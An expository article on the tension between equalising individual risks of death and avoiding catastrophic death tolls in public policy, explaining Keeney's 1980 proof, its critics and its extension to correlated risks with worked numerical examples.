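# The conflict between avoiding catastrophes and sharing risk equally

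## Two aims for public risk, and the terms needed to compare them

Governments that regulate deadly hazards, from chemical plants to epidemics, usually start from the expected number of deaths, which they calculate by multiplying each possible death toll by its probability and adding up the results. Of two policies with the same expected deaths, one may put most of the danger on a few people, while the other carries a small chance of killing a great many at once. In economics and decision theory, *risk equity* is the wish to even out people's risks, and *catastrophe aversion* is the wish to avoid large death tolls when expected deaths are held constant. Ralph Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) gave the first formal definitions of both ideas and proved that they conflict when people's risks are independent.

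Suppose two policies each affect the same hundred people. Under the first, one named person dies for certain and the other ninety-nine are safe. Under the second, each person has an independent 1 in 100 risk of death, meaning that one person's death doesn't change anyone else's risk. Both policies have one expected death. Under the second, however, the probability is 0.37 that nobody dies, 0.37 that one person dies, and 0.26 that two or more die. The first policy rules out multiple deaths, but it puts the whole risk on one person instead of sharing it equally.

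Whether the victim is known in advance matters. When Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, asked people about a version in which nobody yet knew who would die, a majority preferred the single certain death. If everyone is equally likely to be that victim, each person's risk is 1 in 100 under both policies, which then differ only in how many people may die.

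### Individual risks and the number of deaths

Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* uses the example of Ann and Bob, the only doctors in a remote village that would struggle to attract new ones. An *individual risk* is one person's probability of dying from a given hazard, written p₁ for Ann and p₂ for Bob. The *fatality distribution* gives the probability of each possible total number of deaths, written π₀ for none, π₁ for one and π₂ for two. Three hazards, each with one expected death, show how the individual risks and the fatality distribution can vary.

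| Hazard | Ann's risk | Bob's risk | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Separate risks | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Shared fate | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Under "separate risks" the two doctors' fates are independent, like two coin tosses. Under "shared fate" a single toss decides for both.

Neither kind of information determines the other. Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2009), in *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity*, describe a country of 100 people, half in each of two cities, with a hurricane approaching. Each city has a 10% chance of destruction, at most one will be hit, and the government can either remove the danger to one city or halve it in both. If it protects one city, fifty people face a 10% risk and fifty face none. If it halves the danger in both, everyone faces a 5% risk. Both options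 have the same fatality distribution, a 10% chance that fifty people die and a 90% chance that nobody does, so they differ only in how the risk is shared. In the second example, four passengers on a sinking boat have a lifeboat built for two. They can draw lots for the seats, in which case exactly two people die, or all climb in and face a 50% chance of drowning together. Each passenger's risk is 1/2 under either option, so the options differ only in the distribution of the number of deaths.

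*Risk equity* is a preference for more equal individual risks when expected deaths are held constant. It is based on the *equalising risk transfer*, which shifts some probability of death from a person at higher risk to a person at lower risk without reversing their order. Economists call this a Pigou–Dalton transfer, the name they also use for the equivalent transfer of income. If the two people's risks are p₁ and p₂, with p₁ greater than p₂, the transfer changes them to p₁ − δ and p₂ + δ, where δ is at most half their difference. If Ann's risk is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/4, the largest such transfer is 1/8, which leaves both at 3/8.

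The definition requires only two policies under which the same people face different risks, as with the two ways of spending the hurricane budget. Nothing physical has to pass from one person to another. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich make this point in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (2017), in reply to Cox's 2012 objection that a risk of death, unlike money, cannot be handed to someone else.

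For deaths, the comparison goes in the opposite direction, towards more spread. In "Ann alone", exactly one person is certain to die. Moving half of the probability from "one dies" and dividing it evenly between "nobody dies" and "both die" gives the fatality distribution of "separate risks". Moving the remaining half in the same way gives "shared fate". Expected deaths stay at one throughout, but the extreme outcomes become more likely. Statisticians call this a *mean-preserving spread*, and a fatality distribution is *more catastrophic* than another if it is a mean-preserving spread of it.

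*Catastrophe aversion* is a preference for the less catastrophic of two distributions with equal expected deaths. If it considered only the death toll, a catastrophe-averse village would rank "Ann alone" first and "shared fate" last. The opposite preference is *catastrophe acceptance*, and indifference is *catastrophe neutrality*. "Catastrophe" is a technical term here, so even two deaths can make a distribution more catastrophic, but the definition also covers large death tolls. In Stefánsson's illustration, a one in a million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death.

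The variance of the death toll is a simpler measure, and a more catastrophic distribution always has a higher variance. But as Rheinberger and Treich (2016) point out in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, a distribution with a higher variance is not always more catastrophic. Suppose one hazard kills nobody or two people with equal probability. Another kills nobody with probability 0.3, one person with probability 0.6 and four people with probability 0.1. Both have one expected death, and the variances are 1 and 1.2, but neither is a spread of the other. Someone who minds only deaths beyond the first will prefer the second hazard (0.3 such deaths on average, against 0.5), and someone who minds only deaths beyond the second will prefer the first (none, against 0.2). Neither person ever prefers a spread, yet they disagree about these two hazards, so "more catastrophic" leaves some pairs of hazards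 unranked.

### Scoring the death toll

Keeney's analysis assumes a planner who follows expected utility theory. The planner gives every possible number of deaths d a score u(d), with higher scores for better outcomes, and weights each score by its probability. For two people:

expected utility = π₀u(0) + π₁u(1) + π₂u(2)

The planner chooses the policy with the highest total, so the planner's attitude to catastrophe depends on the shape of u. Suppose the planner can swap one certain death for an even chance of none or two. The swap is equally likely to raise the score by u(0) − u(1), by avoiding the first death, or to lower it by u(1) − u(2), by adding a second. If u is *concave*, each further death lowers the score by more than the one before, so the possible loss is larger than the possible gain and the planner refuses the swap. If u is *convex*, each further death lowers the score by less,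 and the planner accepts. If u is a straight line, the gain and loss are equal and the planner is indifferent.

Three simple functions show the effect on the doctors' hazards:

| Hazard | u = −d² (concave) | u = −d (straight line) | u = −√d (convex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann alone | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Separate risks | −1.5 | −1 | −0.85 |
| Shared fate | −2 | −1 | −0.71 |

The same holds for any number of people, and Bernard and colleagues use it to define "more catastrophic": one distribution is more catastrophic than another with the same expected deaths if no concave function gives it a higher expected score. Part of the literature instead measures disutility, where a higher number is worse, so catastrophe aversion corresponds to a convex curve. Rheinberger and Treich, for example, use the disutility d^γ, which is convex when the exponent γ is above 1.

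A function of this kind depends only on the number of deaths. It would give "Ann alone" the same score as a coin toss to decide which of the two doctors died, even though the difference would matter to Ann.

That difference is one of timing. An *ex ante* judgment compares people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, while an *ex post* judgment compares who lives and who dies in each possible outcome. Risk equity is ex ante because it concerns probabilities of dying, and catastrophe aversion is ex post because it concerns how many deaths each outcome contains. Equality can also be ex post, meaning that in each possible outcome either everyone lives or everyone dies. "Separate risks" and "shared fate" both treat Ann and Bob equally ex ante, but only "shared fate" is sure to treat them equally ex post, since separate risks leave an even chance that one doctor dies and the other survives.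 "Shared fate" is also the most catastrophic of the three hazards. Someone who wants the doctors to share the same outcome would rank it best, and someone who dreads a village with no doctor would rank it worst.

### Limits on personal risk and limits on large accidents

Safety regulators pursue both aims and use separate numerical criteria for each. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) in 2001, describes an "equity-based criterion", which starts from everyone's right to a certain level of protection and in practice often becomes a cap on the risk that any individual may face. HSE put the cap at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. A cap promotes equality only by limiting the highest risks, since it leaves differences below the limit alone. HSE conceded that its limits "rarely bite".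 In construction, for example, the death rate in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 21,000. For accidents with many victims, HSE used F-N curves, which plot the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people against N. It proposed to treat the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

A regulator can extend a single point like this into a line on logarithmic axes, with a slope that reflects its attitude to catastrophe. With a slope of 1 (ignoring the minus sign), accidents ten times as large must be ten times as rare, so the limit for 500 or more deaths would be 1 in 50,000 a year. With a slope of 2, it would be 1 in 500,000. Rheinberger and Treich treat slopes above 1 as catastrophe averse and slopes below 1 as catastrophe accepting, so a limit on large accidents is catastrophe averse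 only if the permitted frequency falls more than in proportion to the accident's size.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation still uses the double approach. In *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), which builds on the HSE document, it considers both the risk to the most exposed individual and the risk to society, with targets for accidents that could cause 100 or more deaths. Rheinberger and Treich complain that tolerability limits on large accidents lack a good theoretical grounding. Intuition is also little help in choosing a slope, as two cases about air travel show.

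### Who should fly together?

The US President and Vice President do not travel together, a practice Rheinberger and Treich use as their main example of a less catastrophic choice. Let p be the chance that a flight crashes and kills those aboard. If the two leaders share an aircraft, both die with probability p and otherwise both live. If they fly separately, both die with probability p², exactly one dies with probability 2p(1 − p), and both live with probability (1 − p)². Expected deaths are 2p in either case, and each leader's own risk is p. If p is 1 in 100, a deliberately high figure, separate flights cut the chance of losing both from 1% to 0.01% but nearly double the chance of losing at least one, from 1% to 1.99%. Most people seem to think this is worthwhile, because the Vice President can replace the President and the country can cope with one death far better than two.

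The economist Thomas Schelling described the opposite case in 1968, in a passage that Rheinberger and Treich quote. A family of four must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective, but nobody knows which. Suppose the defective aircraft is certain to crash and kill everyone on it. Each family member then has a 1 in 4 risk of dying, however they divide up. If each takes a different aircraft, exactly one of them dies and the other three mourn. If they fly together, there is a 3 in 4 chance that all live and a 1 in 4 chance that all die. Schelling thought it should be possible to persuade them to fly together, since that nearly eliminates the prospect of bereavement, and that society should support that choice.

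Individual risks are equal in both cases whatever the travellers decide, so risk equity does not affect the choice. The disagreement is entirely about the fatality distribution, and it comes from the relationships between the travellers. Rheinberger and Treich suggest that the President, when travelling with family, should take the same plane as they do, for Schelling's reason. A single function of the number of deaths cannot justify both separate aircraft for the two leaders and a shared one for the President and a spouse, because each arrangement gives both pairs the same probabilities of zero, one and two deaths. Much of the formal work on public risk sets such relationships aside and treats people as interchangeable, so it compares only individual risks and death tolls.

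## Keeney's proof for independent risks

Large projects such as power plants often put a small group of people at risk while a different group gets the benefits. Keeney wrote two papers in 1980 on how to define a fair distribution of that risk. In *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk*, he looked for scoring functions that fit various attitudes to risk equity. *Equity and Public Risk* gives the general result that any function of the number of deaths that favours more equal risks must be "risk prone", the decision theorist's term for convex. A planner who uses such a function therefore accepts catastrophes.

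The proof needs three assumptions. First, the planner maximises expected utility. Second, the utility u depends only on how many people die, not on who they are or how they came to be at risk. Third, people's risks are independent, both before and after any change of policy, so the chance of two people both dying is the product of their individual risks.

### Two people

If Ann's risk is p₁ and Bob's is p₂, the fatality distribution is:

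π₂ = p₁p₂

π₁ = p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁) = p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂

π₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = 1 − p₁ − p₂ + p₁p₂

Multiplying each probability by its score and collecting terms gives:

expected utility = u(0) + (p₁ + p₂)[u(1) − u(0)] + p₁p₂[u(2) − 2u(1) + u(0)]

An equalising risk transfer has no effect on the first two terms, since u(0) is a constant and p₁ + p₂ is the expected number of deaths. It changes only the product p₁p₂ in the third. If the transfer moves δ from Ann, who has the higher risk, to Bob, the new product is:

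(p₁ − δ)(p₂ + δ) = p₁p₂ + δ(p₁ − p₂ − δ)

Since δ is at most half the gap between the two risks, p₁ − p₂ − δ is positive and the product goes up. (For the same reason, a square has a larger area than any other rectangle with the same perimeter.) Equalising the risks therefore always makes it more likely that both people die.

Whether the planner approves of the transfer depends on the sign of the last bracket, which can be rewritten as [u(0) − u(1)] − [u(1) − u(2)], the loss from the first death minus the loss from the second. If the first loss is larger, the bracket is positive, u is convex, and the planner approves. If the second loss is larger, u is concave, and the planner rejects every equalising transfer. If the losses are equal, the bracket is zero and the planner is indifferent. This is why Keeney observed that two common indicators, the expected number of deaths and the average risk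 per person, do nothing to promote equity.

In an example that Bernard and colleagues use, the largest equalising transfer takes risks of 0.5 and 0.25 to 0.375 each. If the risks are still independent afterwards, the results are:

| | Ann's risk | Bob's risk | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die | Score with u = −d² | Score with u = −√d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.125 | −1 | −0.677 |
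| After | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.3906 | 0.4688 | 0.1406 | −1.031 | −0.668 |

Expected deaths are 0.75 in both rows. From the first row to the second, the probability of exactly one death falls by about 0.031, and the probabilities of zero and two deaths each rise by half that amount. This is a mean-preserving spread, so the second row is more catastrophic, with a lower concave score and a higher convex score.

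The variance of the death toll helps to explain why equality has this effect. When risks are independent, a person with risk p adds p(1 − p) to the variance, which is zero for someone certain to die or certain to live and highest for someone with an even chance. If one person is very likely to die and another is very likely to survive, the planner can predict the total quite well. Moving both risks towards the middle makes each person's fate less predictable, and so makes the total less predictable too.

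### Any number of people

Other people at risk complicate the sum but not the conclusion. Let k be the number of deaths among everyone except Ann and Bob. The total is then k, k + 1 or k + 2, so for a given k the transfer changes expected utility by:

δ(p₁ − p₂ − δ) × [u(k + 2) − 2u(k + 1) + u(k)]

The overall change is the average of this expression over all values of k, weighted by their probabilities. Because the risks are independent, the probabilities for k don't depend on what happens to Ann and Bob, so a transfer between the two doesn't change those probabilities. If u is convex, none of the brackets is negative, so the transfer cannot lower the score. If u is concave, none is positive, so the transfer cannot raise it. Bernard and colleagues prove the general case in the same way, by incorporating the other people into a new function that is concave whenever the original is.

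The converse also holds. Suppose a planner welcomes every equalising transfer, whatever risks the other people face. If exactly k of the others are sure to die and the rest are sure to live, only one bracket remains, and it must be positive. Since k can be any number from zero to the total number of other people, the function must be convex everywhere.

A function with a mixed shape does not avoid this problem. Suppose the first death lowers the score by 3 points, the second by 4 and the third by 1, and a third person, Cara, is also at risk. Equalising Ann's and Bob's risks lowers the expected score if Cara is safe, but raises it if Cara's risk is above 1/4. A planner with this function has no consistent preference for equal risks, and it is hard to see why Cara's risk should determine whether Ann and Bob ought to share theirs equally.

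For some functions, the expected score can be calculated directly even for large groups. If the score is 1 when nobody dies and halves with each death, it is a convex function of the number of deaths, d. Because the risks are independent, the expected score is the product of 1 − p/2 for each person, where p is that person's risk of death. For a hundred people, it is 0.5 if one is certain to die and the others are safe, and 0.61 if each has a risk of 1/100. With the concave function u = −2^d, under which each death doubles the loss, sharing the risk equally lowers the expected score from −2 to −2.70.

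Ninety-nine equalising transfers turn one person's certain death into equal risks for all 100 people. Each transfer moves a 1/100 chance of death from the doomed person to someone who was safe, and each makes the distribution more catastrophic. The chance of two or more deaths rises from zero to about 24% after forty-nine transfers and 26.4% at the end, when there is also a 0.3% chance of five or more.

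*Murdering Statistical Lives* (Linnerooth, 1982) gives a less extreme comparison to illustrate a dilemma that Keeney had described in 1978. In one group of ten people, two face a 0.10 risk of death; in another, four face a 0.05 risk. Linnerooth's practical case is an oil-fired power station whose workers face a high risk of accidents while a larger number of local people face a lower risk from polluted air. The budget will cover either site improvements or air scrubbers, but not both. Linnerooth was interested in whether the people at higher risk should come first and left catastrophes aside, but the example also illustrates the conflict. Both groups have 0.2 expected deaths. Spreading the risk over four people instead of two raises the chance of two or more deaths from 1% to 1.4%, but also raises the chance of no deaths from 81% to 81.5%.

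Bernard and colleagues note that Hoeffding in 1956 and Karlin and Novikoff in 1963 had published analogous results in mathematical statistics before Keeney's proof. In statistical terms, each person is a trial with two possible results, and each death is a "success". For a given average probability, the number of successes in independent trials is most spread out when every trial has the same probability. Keeney applied this to public policy by connecting it with what a planner might want.

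### How large is the conflict?

When everyone's risk is small, equalising the risks barely raises the variance of the death toll. The variance is the sum of the individual risks, which is the expected number of deaths, minus the sum of their squares. Equalising the risks while keeping expected deaths the same changes only the squares. If nobody's risk is above 1 in 1,000, the limit that HSE set for workers, the squares add up to at most a thousandth of the expected deaths, so even complete equality would raise the variance by at most about 0.1%.

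Independent risks also rarely produce what most people would call a catastrophe. If a million people each face an independent one-in-a-million risk of death, the expected number of deaths is one, and the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. The conflict is substantial when some people are almost certain to die, as in the example of the doomed person, but much smaller for the low risks that regulators usually deal with. Very large accidents generally have a common cause that affects many people at once, which the independence assumption excludes. Bernard and colleagues conclude that Keeney's result has "limited relevance for real-world catastrophic events" and extend it to correlated risks.

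### What the proof rules out

No function of total deaths can favour both more equal risks and less catastrophic distributions, because it would have to be both convex and concave. A linear function avoids this contradiction only because it favours neither.

A planner with a different scoring rule would still face a conflict, because part of the result concerns the hazards and does not depend on the rule. When risks are independent and expected deaths stay the same, shifting risk between people to make it more equal always makes the fatality distribution more catastrophic.

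Keeney's definition of a catastrophe was narrower than the one based on mean-preserving spreads. According to Stefánsson, it compares only hazards that kill either a fixed number of people or nobody. A probability p of k deaths is more catastrophic than a probability p′ of a smaller number k′ if the expected deaths, pk and p′k′, are equal. A planner who is averse to catastrophe in this sense must lose more points per death in a large accident than in a small one. A convex function assigns a smaller loss per death in the large accident. With u = −√d, four deaths cost 2 points, or 0.5 each, while a hundred deaths cost 10 points, or 0.1 each. The conflict with risk equity therefore also holds under the narrower definition.

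A planner can still rationally care about both aims. One way is to score deaths with the concave function −d² and subtract a penalty for inequality, equal to some weight times the square of the gap between Ann's risk and Bob's. In the example with risks of 0.5 and 0.25, full equality lowers the expected score for deaths by 0.031 and reduces the squared gap by 0.0625. The planner should therefore equalise the risks if the weight is above one half and leave them alone if it is below. This rule is consistent, but it depends on each person's risk as well as the number of deaths.

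The proof also does not apply to measures that save lives overall. If a safety barrier cuts Ann's risk of death from 0.5 to 0.25 and Bob's stays at 0.25, their risks become equal, expected deaths fall from 0.75 to 0.5, and the chance that both die falls from 0.125 to 0.0625. Keeney's conflict arises only when no such improvements remain, or when the planner has to choose between policies with the same expected deaths.

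### A doomed person and a fair draw

It may seem odd that a function of total deaths can respond to inequality at all. With two independent risks it can, because the fatality distribution contains enough information to work out the gap:

(p₁ − p₂)² = (p₁ + p₂)² − 4π₂

If two people face independent risks and the expected number of deaths is fixed, a higher chance that both die means a smaller gap between their risks. A convex function gives a higher value to options with a higher chance that both die, so it favors more equal risks only indirectly.

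Without independence, the probabilities of different numbers of deaths can be the same whether or not the risk is shared equally. Any function of the number of deaths gives Ann's certain death the same score as a coin toss to decide which doctor dies, because one doctor dies either way. Most people would think the toss fairer.

The economist and philosopher John Broome raised this problem soon after Keeney's papers came out. In *Equity in Risk Bearing* (1982), he concluded that the utility functions of expected utility theory are incompatible with valuing fairness, and that Keeney's inference about risk proneness is invalid. Sarin (1983), in *Measuring Equity in Public Risk*, restates the argument with two people and connects it to a more general objection that the economist Peter Diamond had made in 1967. If it is equally bad for either person to die, then in expected utility theory a lottery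 between the two deaths is exactly as bad as either one, even though the lottery is fairer.

Suppose a planner prefers separate risks of 1/2 for Ann and Bob to certain death for Ann alone. If the planner's values depend only on the number of deaths, u has to be convex. But the planner may instead object to singling Ann out. Such a planner could rank the coin toss first, the separate risks second and Ann's certain death last, perhaps because the toss is fair and rules out a double death. No function of the number of deaths gives that ranking, because exactly one person dies in both the first option and the last. Keeney therefore cannot infer the shape of u from a wish for fairness.

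In a survey by Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, most people preferred one certain but unidentified death to independent risks. On Keeney's account, someone who favours equal risks should choose the independent risks. But individual risks are equal under both options, so risk equity gives no reason to prefer either. The answers count against a convex function of deaths, but they do not show that the respondents were indifferent to how risk is shared.

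Sarin responded by separately measuring the number of deaths, the equality of people's risks and the equality of their fates. In Sarin's worked example, the coin toss and Ann's certain death score the same on deaths and on equality of fates, so any positive weight on equal risks ranks the toss higher. Once fairness has its own term, the function for deaths no longer has to be convex, and Sarin expected it to be concave, especially in large populations. Keeney and the decision analyst Robert Winkler took a similar step in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985), which added a separate measure of ex ante equity to a model that also covers deaths and ex post equity.

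Broome's objection is a convincing criticism of how Keeney represented fairness. It does not affect the algebra for independent risks, because equalising them makes a double death more likely whatever the planner thinks about fairness. But it means that preferring equal risks is not evidence that someone accepts catastrophes.

### Can one person's risk go to another?

By 2012 several researchers had used measures of income inequality, such as the Atkinson index, to compare how different pollution controls distribute the risk of death. Cox (2012), in *Why Income Inequality Indexes Do Not Apply to Health Risks*, called such applications "neither logically coherent nor necessarily ethically desirable". One of Cox's reasons was the objection already made to the equalising transfer, that nobody can hand over a risk of death.

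Harper, Ruder and colleagues (2013), in *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses*, reply that health policy redistributes risk all the time. For instance, a regulator's choice between tradable pollution permits and fixed limits for each plant may change which neighbourhoods breathe the dirtier air. Keeney's proof requires only that policies can shift risk between people in this way.

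Other parts of Cox's critique apply to particular indexes. Sheriff and Maguire (2020), in *Health Risk, Inequality Indexes, and Environmental Justice*, agree that the Atkinson formula goes wrong when risk replaces income, because it gives extra weight to people with low values, who are then the safest people instead of the poorest. The index also depends on ratios, so it assigns the same inequality to risks of 0.001 and 0.0002 as to risks of 1 and 0.2. Sheriff and Maguire fix the first fault by changing the sign of a parameter and avoid the second with a measure based on absolute differences. Keeney's definition avoids both because it uses the absolute gap between two people's risks. That gap is 0.0008 for the first pair of risks above and 0.8 for the second, and it is the same whether the planner counts chances of dying or chances of surviving.

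Cox also argued that comparisons of risk should allow for its many dimensions and its changes over time. This objection is harder to answer, because an individual risk in Keeney's sense covers only one hazard. Suppose a chemical plant exposes Ann to a risk of 3 in 1,000 and Bob to 1 in 1,000, while their risks from everything else are 1 and 5 in 1,000. Moving 1 in 1,000 from Ann to Bob makes their risks from the plant equal, but it widens the gap in their total risks from about 2 in 1,000 to about 4 in 1,000, because Bob was already in more danger overall. A planner who wants to equalise people's overall chances of survival would have to define p₁ and p₂ as risks of death from all causes. The same algebra then applies, provided those overall risks are independent.

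## How correlation between people's risks changes the conflict

When a common cause such as an earthquake or an epidemic threatens many people, if one person dies, others are more likely to die too. But if a storm can hit only one of two towns, deaths in one mean that the other is safe. Statisticians call any such link *dependence*. Bernard and colleagues allowed for dependence in Keeney's problem and found that a policy's effect on it can strengthen, weaken or remove the conflict.

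### Same individual risks, different death tolls

For two people, one number is enough to measure dependence. The *correlation* of their risks, ρ, is zero if the risks are independent, positive if the two tend to die together, and negative if one person's death makes the other's less likely. The chance that both die is:

π₂ = p₁p₂ + ρs₁s₂

Here s₁ = √(p₁(1 − p₁)) is the standard deviation of Ann's risk, a measure of how uncertain her fate is, and s₂ is the same measure for Bob. If ρ is zero, only the product from Keeney's proof remains.

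Suppose that Ann's risk is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/4, and that neither changes. The fatality distribution still depends on how their fates are linked:

| Link between the two | Correlation | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob dies only if Ann does | 0.577 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.69 |
| Independent | 0 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.44 |
| They never die together | −0.577 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0.19 |

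When two people's individual risks are fixed, a higher correlation between them makes deaths more catastrophic. The formula for π₂ shows that raising the correlation raises the chance that both die. Expected deaths, π₁ + 2π₂, stay the same, so if π₂ rises by some amount, π₁ must fall by twice that amount. π₀ must then rise by the same amount as π₂ for the probabilities to add up to one. This moves probability from the middle outcome to the two extremes in equal parts, which is a mean-preserving spread. The argument also works in reverse, so for two people with fixed risks, "more correlated", "more likely to die together" and "more catastrophic" all describe the same change.

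The variance also rises with the correlation ρ, since it equals s₁² + s₂² + 2ρs₁s₂. For two people and a fixed expected number of deaths, a higher variance always means a more catastrophic distribution, but this doesn't always hold for larger groups.

### The critical correlation

An equalising risk transfer changes the individual risks, and it may change the correlation as well. Let δ be the size of the transfer, ρ′ the correlation afterwards, and s₁′ and s₂′ the new standard deviations, calculated from the new risks p₁ − δ and p₂ + δ. The chance that both die is now:

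π₂′ = p₁p₂ + δ(p₁ − p₂ − δ) + ρ′s₁′s₂′

The middle term is the increase that drives Keeney's result. Expected deaths are still constant, so the new distribution is more catastrophic exactly when π₂′ is above π₂. Setting the two equal and solving for ρ′ gives the *critical correlation*:

ρ* = [ρs₁s₂ − δ(p₁ − p₂ − δ)] / (s₁′s₂′)

The transfer makes risks more equal. It also makes deaths less catastrophic if the correlation after the transfer is below ρ*, but more catastrophic if it is above ρ*.

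In the earlier example, a transfer of 1/8 brings independent risks of 0.5 and 0.25 to 3/8 each. The first term in the numerator is zero because ρ is zero, and the second is 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64. Each new standard deviation is √(3/8 × 5/8), so the denominator is 15/64. The critical correlation is therefore −1/15, or about −0.067. Keeney assumed a correlation of zero after the transfer, which is only slightly above this threshold.

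Bernard and colleagues compare three ways of reaching equal risks of 3/8:

| | Correlation | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die | Change in the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | 0 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 | |
| Swapped scenario | −1/15 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 | None |
| Never together | −0.6 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | Less catastrophic |
| Always together | 1 | 5/8 | 0 | 3/8 | More catastrophic |

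Ann's and Bob's risks can be made equal without changing the number of deaths in any scenario. The original situation consists of eight equally likely scenarios. Ann dies alone in three, Bob dies alone in one, both die in one and nobody dies in three. If Bob dies instead of Ann in one of the three scenarios where she would have died alone, her risk falls from 4/8 to 3/8 and his rises from 2/8 to 3/8.

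There is always enough probability to make a swap of this kind, whatever the original dependence between the risks, because the chance that Ann alone dies exceeds the chance that Bob alone dies by p₁ − p₂, which is at least 2δ. Risks can therefore always be made more equal without making the death toll more spread out. In Keeney's model, equalizing risks does spread out the death toll, because the risks must go back to being independent after each transfer.

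The conflict persists if the correlation stays the same or rises. Bernard and colleagues prove this for every attainable starting correlation, including negative ones. For example, if Ann and Bob initially have no chance of dying together, their correlation is −0.577. Equalising their risks while keeping that correlation raises the chance that both die from zero to 0.5%. To keep that chance at zero, the correlation would have to fall to −0.6.

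If two people's risks are already closely linked, the planner has more room to equalise them without making a double death more likely. Suppose Bob dies only when Ann does, so that both die with probability 1/4. The critical correlation for full equality is then 7/15, or about 0.47. A policy that equalised their risks and made them independent would cut the chance of a double death from 25% to 14%. Policies can also make risks more correlated. Bernard and colleagues mention a car navigation system that evens out drivers' risks but could fail in every car on the same day.

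For the low risks that regulators usually handle, a change in correlation can easily matter more than the transfer of risk. Suppose Ann faces a risk of death of 3 in 1,000 and Bob 1 in 1,000, and a policy moves both to 2 in 1,000. If their risks remain independent, the chance that both die rises from 3 to 4 in a million. If the policy also gives their risks a correlation of 0.01, the chance rises to 24 in a million. A correlation of about −0.0005 would keep it at 3 in a million, so a very slight tendency for one death to exclude the other is enough to remove the conflict.

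### Which correlations are possible

The two people's risks limit how correlated their deaths can be. The probability that both die, π₂, is at most the smaller risk, because both can die only if the safer person does. If the two risks add up to more than one, some overlap is unavoidable, and π₂ is at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. Otherwise it can be as low as zero. Each limit on π₂ corresponds to a limit on the correlation ρ.

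A correlation of 1 is possible only if the two risks are equal, and −1 only if they add up to one. The correlation can therefore take any value from −1 to 1 only when both risks are 1/2. For two people with risks of 1 in 1,000, the lowest possible correlation is about −0.001. If Ann's risk is 1 in 1,000 and Bob's is 1 in 10,000, the highest is about 0.32, even though Bob then dies only in accidents that also kill Ann. A correlation that looks moderate can thus be the highest possible for a given pair of risks.

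Transferring risk from one person to another changes the range of correlations that are possible, so Bernard and colleagues warn against treating equality and correlation as if they could be adjusted separately. An equalising transfer doesn't change the lower limit on the chance of a double death, π₂, because that limit depends only on the sum of the risks. But it raises the upper limit, because it puts the safer person in more danger. In the example with risks of 0.5 and 0.25, π₂ can be anywhere from 0 to 0.25 before the transfer and from 0 to 0.375 afterwards.

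A transfer cannot improve the fatality distribution if the chance that both people die is already as low as possible, which is always the case when one of them is certain to die or certain to live. If their risks after a transfer are as closely linked as possible, the transfer always makes the distribution more catastrophic.

### Three or more people

Larger groups also have a most and a least catastrophic form of dependence. In the most catastrophic form, everyone whose risk is above a single random number between 0 and 1 dies. A person then dies only if everyone at higher risk dies too, and the chance of at least k deaths equals the kth highest individual risk. In the least catastrophic form, the individual risks are arcs laid end to end around a circle of circumference 1, wrapping round again if their total is above 1, and everyone whose arc covers a single random point on the circle dies.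 Each person's risk is unchanged, but the death toll is always one of the two whole numbers on either side of the expected number of deaths, or exactly the expected number if that is whole.

Take risks of 1/2 for Ann, 1/4 for Bob and 1/2 for Cara, which add up to 1.25 expected deaths:

| Dependence | None die | One | Two | Three | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most catastrophic | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.69 |
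| Fully independent | 3/16 | 7/16 | 5/16 | 1/16 | 0.69 |
| Uncorrelated in pairs | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Least catastrophic | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.19 |

Every other fatality distribution with these individual risks lies between the two extremes, but some of those in between cannot be ranked against each other. Correlations between pairs of people determine the variance of the death toll but not its whole distribution. In both middle rows, every pair has a correlation of zero, yet all three people can die in only one of them.

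Keeney's result can therefore fail even if every pair of risks is uncorrelated both before and after a transfer. In Bernard and colleagues' counterexample, Ann's risk is 3/4, Bob's is 1/4 and Cara's is 1/2, and a transfer brings Ann and Bob to 1/2 each. Suppose that afterwards separate coin tosses decide whether Ann and Bob die, and that Cara dies if exactly one of them does. Each pair is uncorrelated, because knowing one person's fate gives no information about any other single person's. But the three fates together are not independent, since the death toll is zero with probability 1/4 and two with probability 3/4.

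Before the transfer in this example, the chances of zero, one, two and three deaths are 1/16, 8/16, 5/16 and 2/16. The transfer removes the 12.5% chance that everyone dies but raises the variance from 0.625 to 0.75. A planner who cares only about avoiding three deaths would favour it, while one who values d deaths at −d² would reject it. Neither distribution is a mean-preserving spread of the other. If all three risks had been independent before and after the transfer, the chance of three deaths would have risen from 9.4% to 12.5%, as Keeney's proof implies. When risks are only pairwise uncorrelated before and after, Bernard and colleagues can prove in general only that the variance rises.

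The critical correlation does carry over to larger groups under a strict condition. The transfer must not change the probability of any outcome in which a bystander dies, so it may change only the chances that Ann dies alone, that Bob dies alone, that only the two of them die, and that nobody dies. The example with Cara breaks this condition. Cara's own risk and correlation with each of the others stay the same, but the transfer changes how Cara's fate depends on Ann's and Bob's together.

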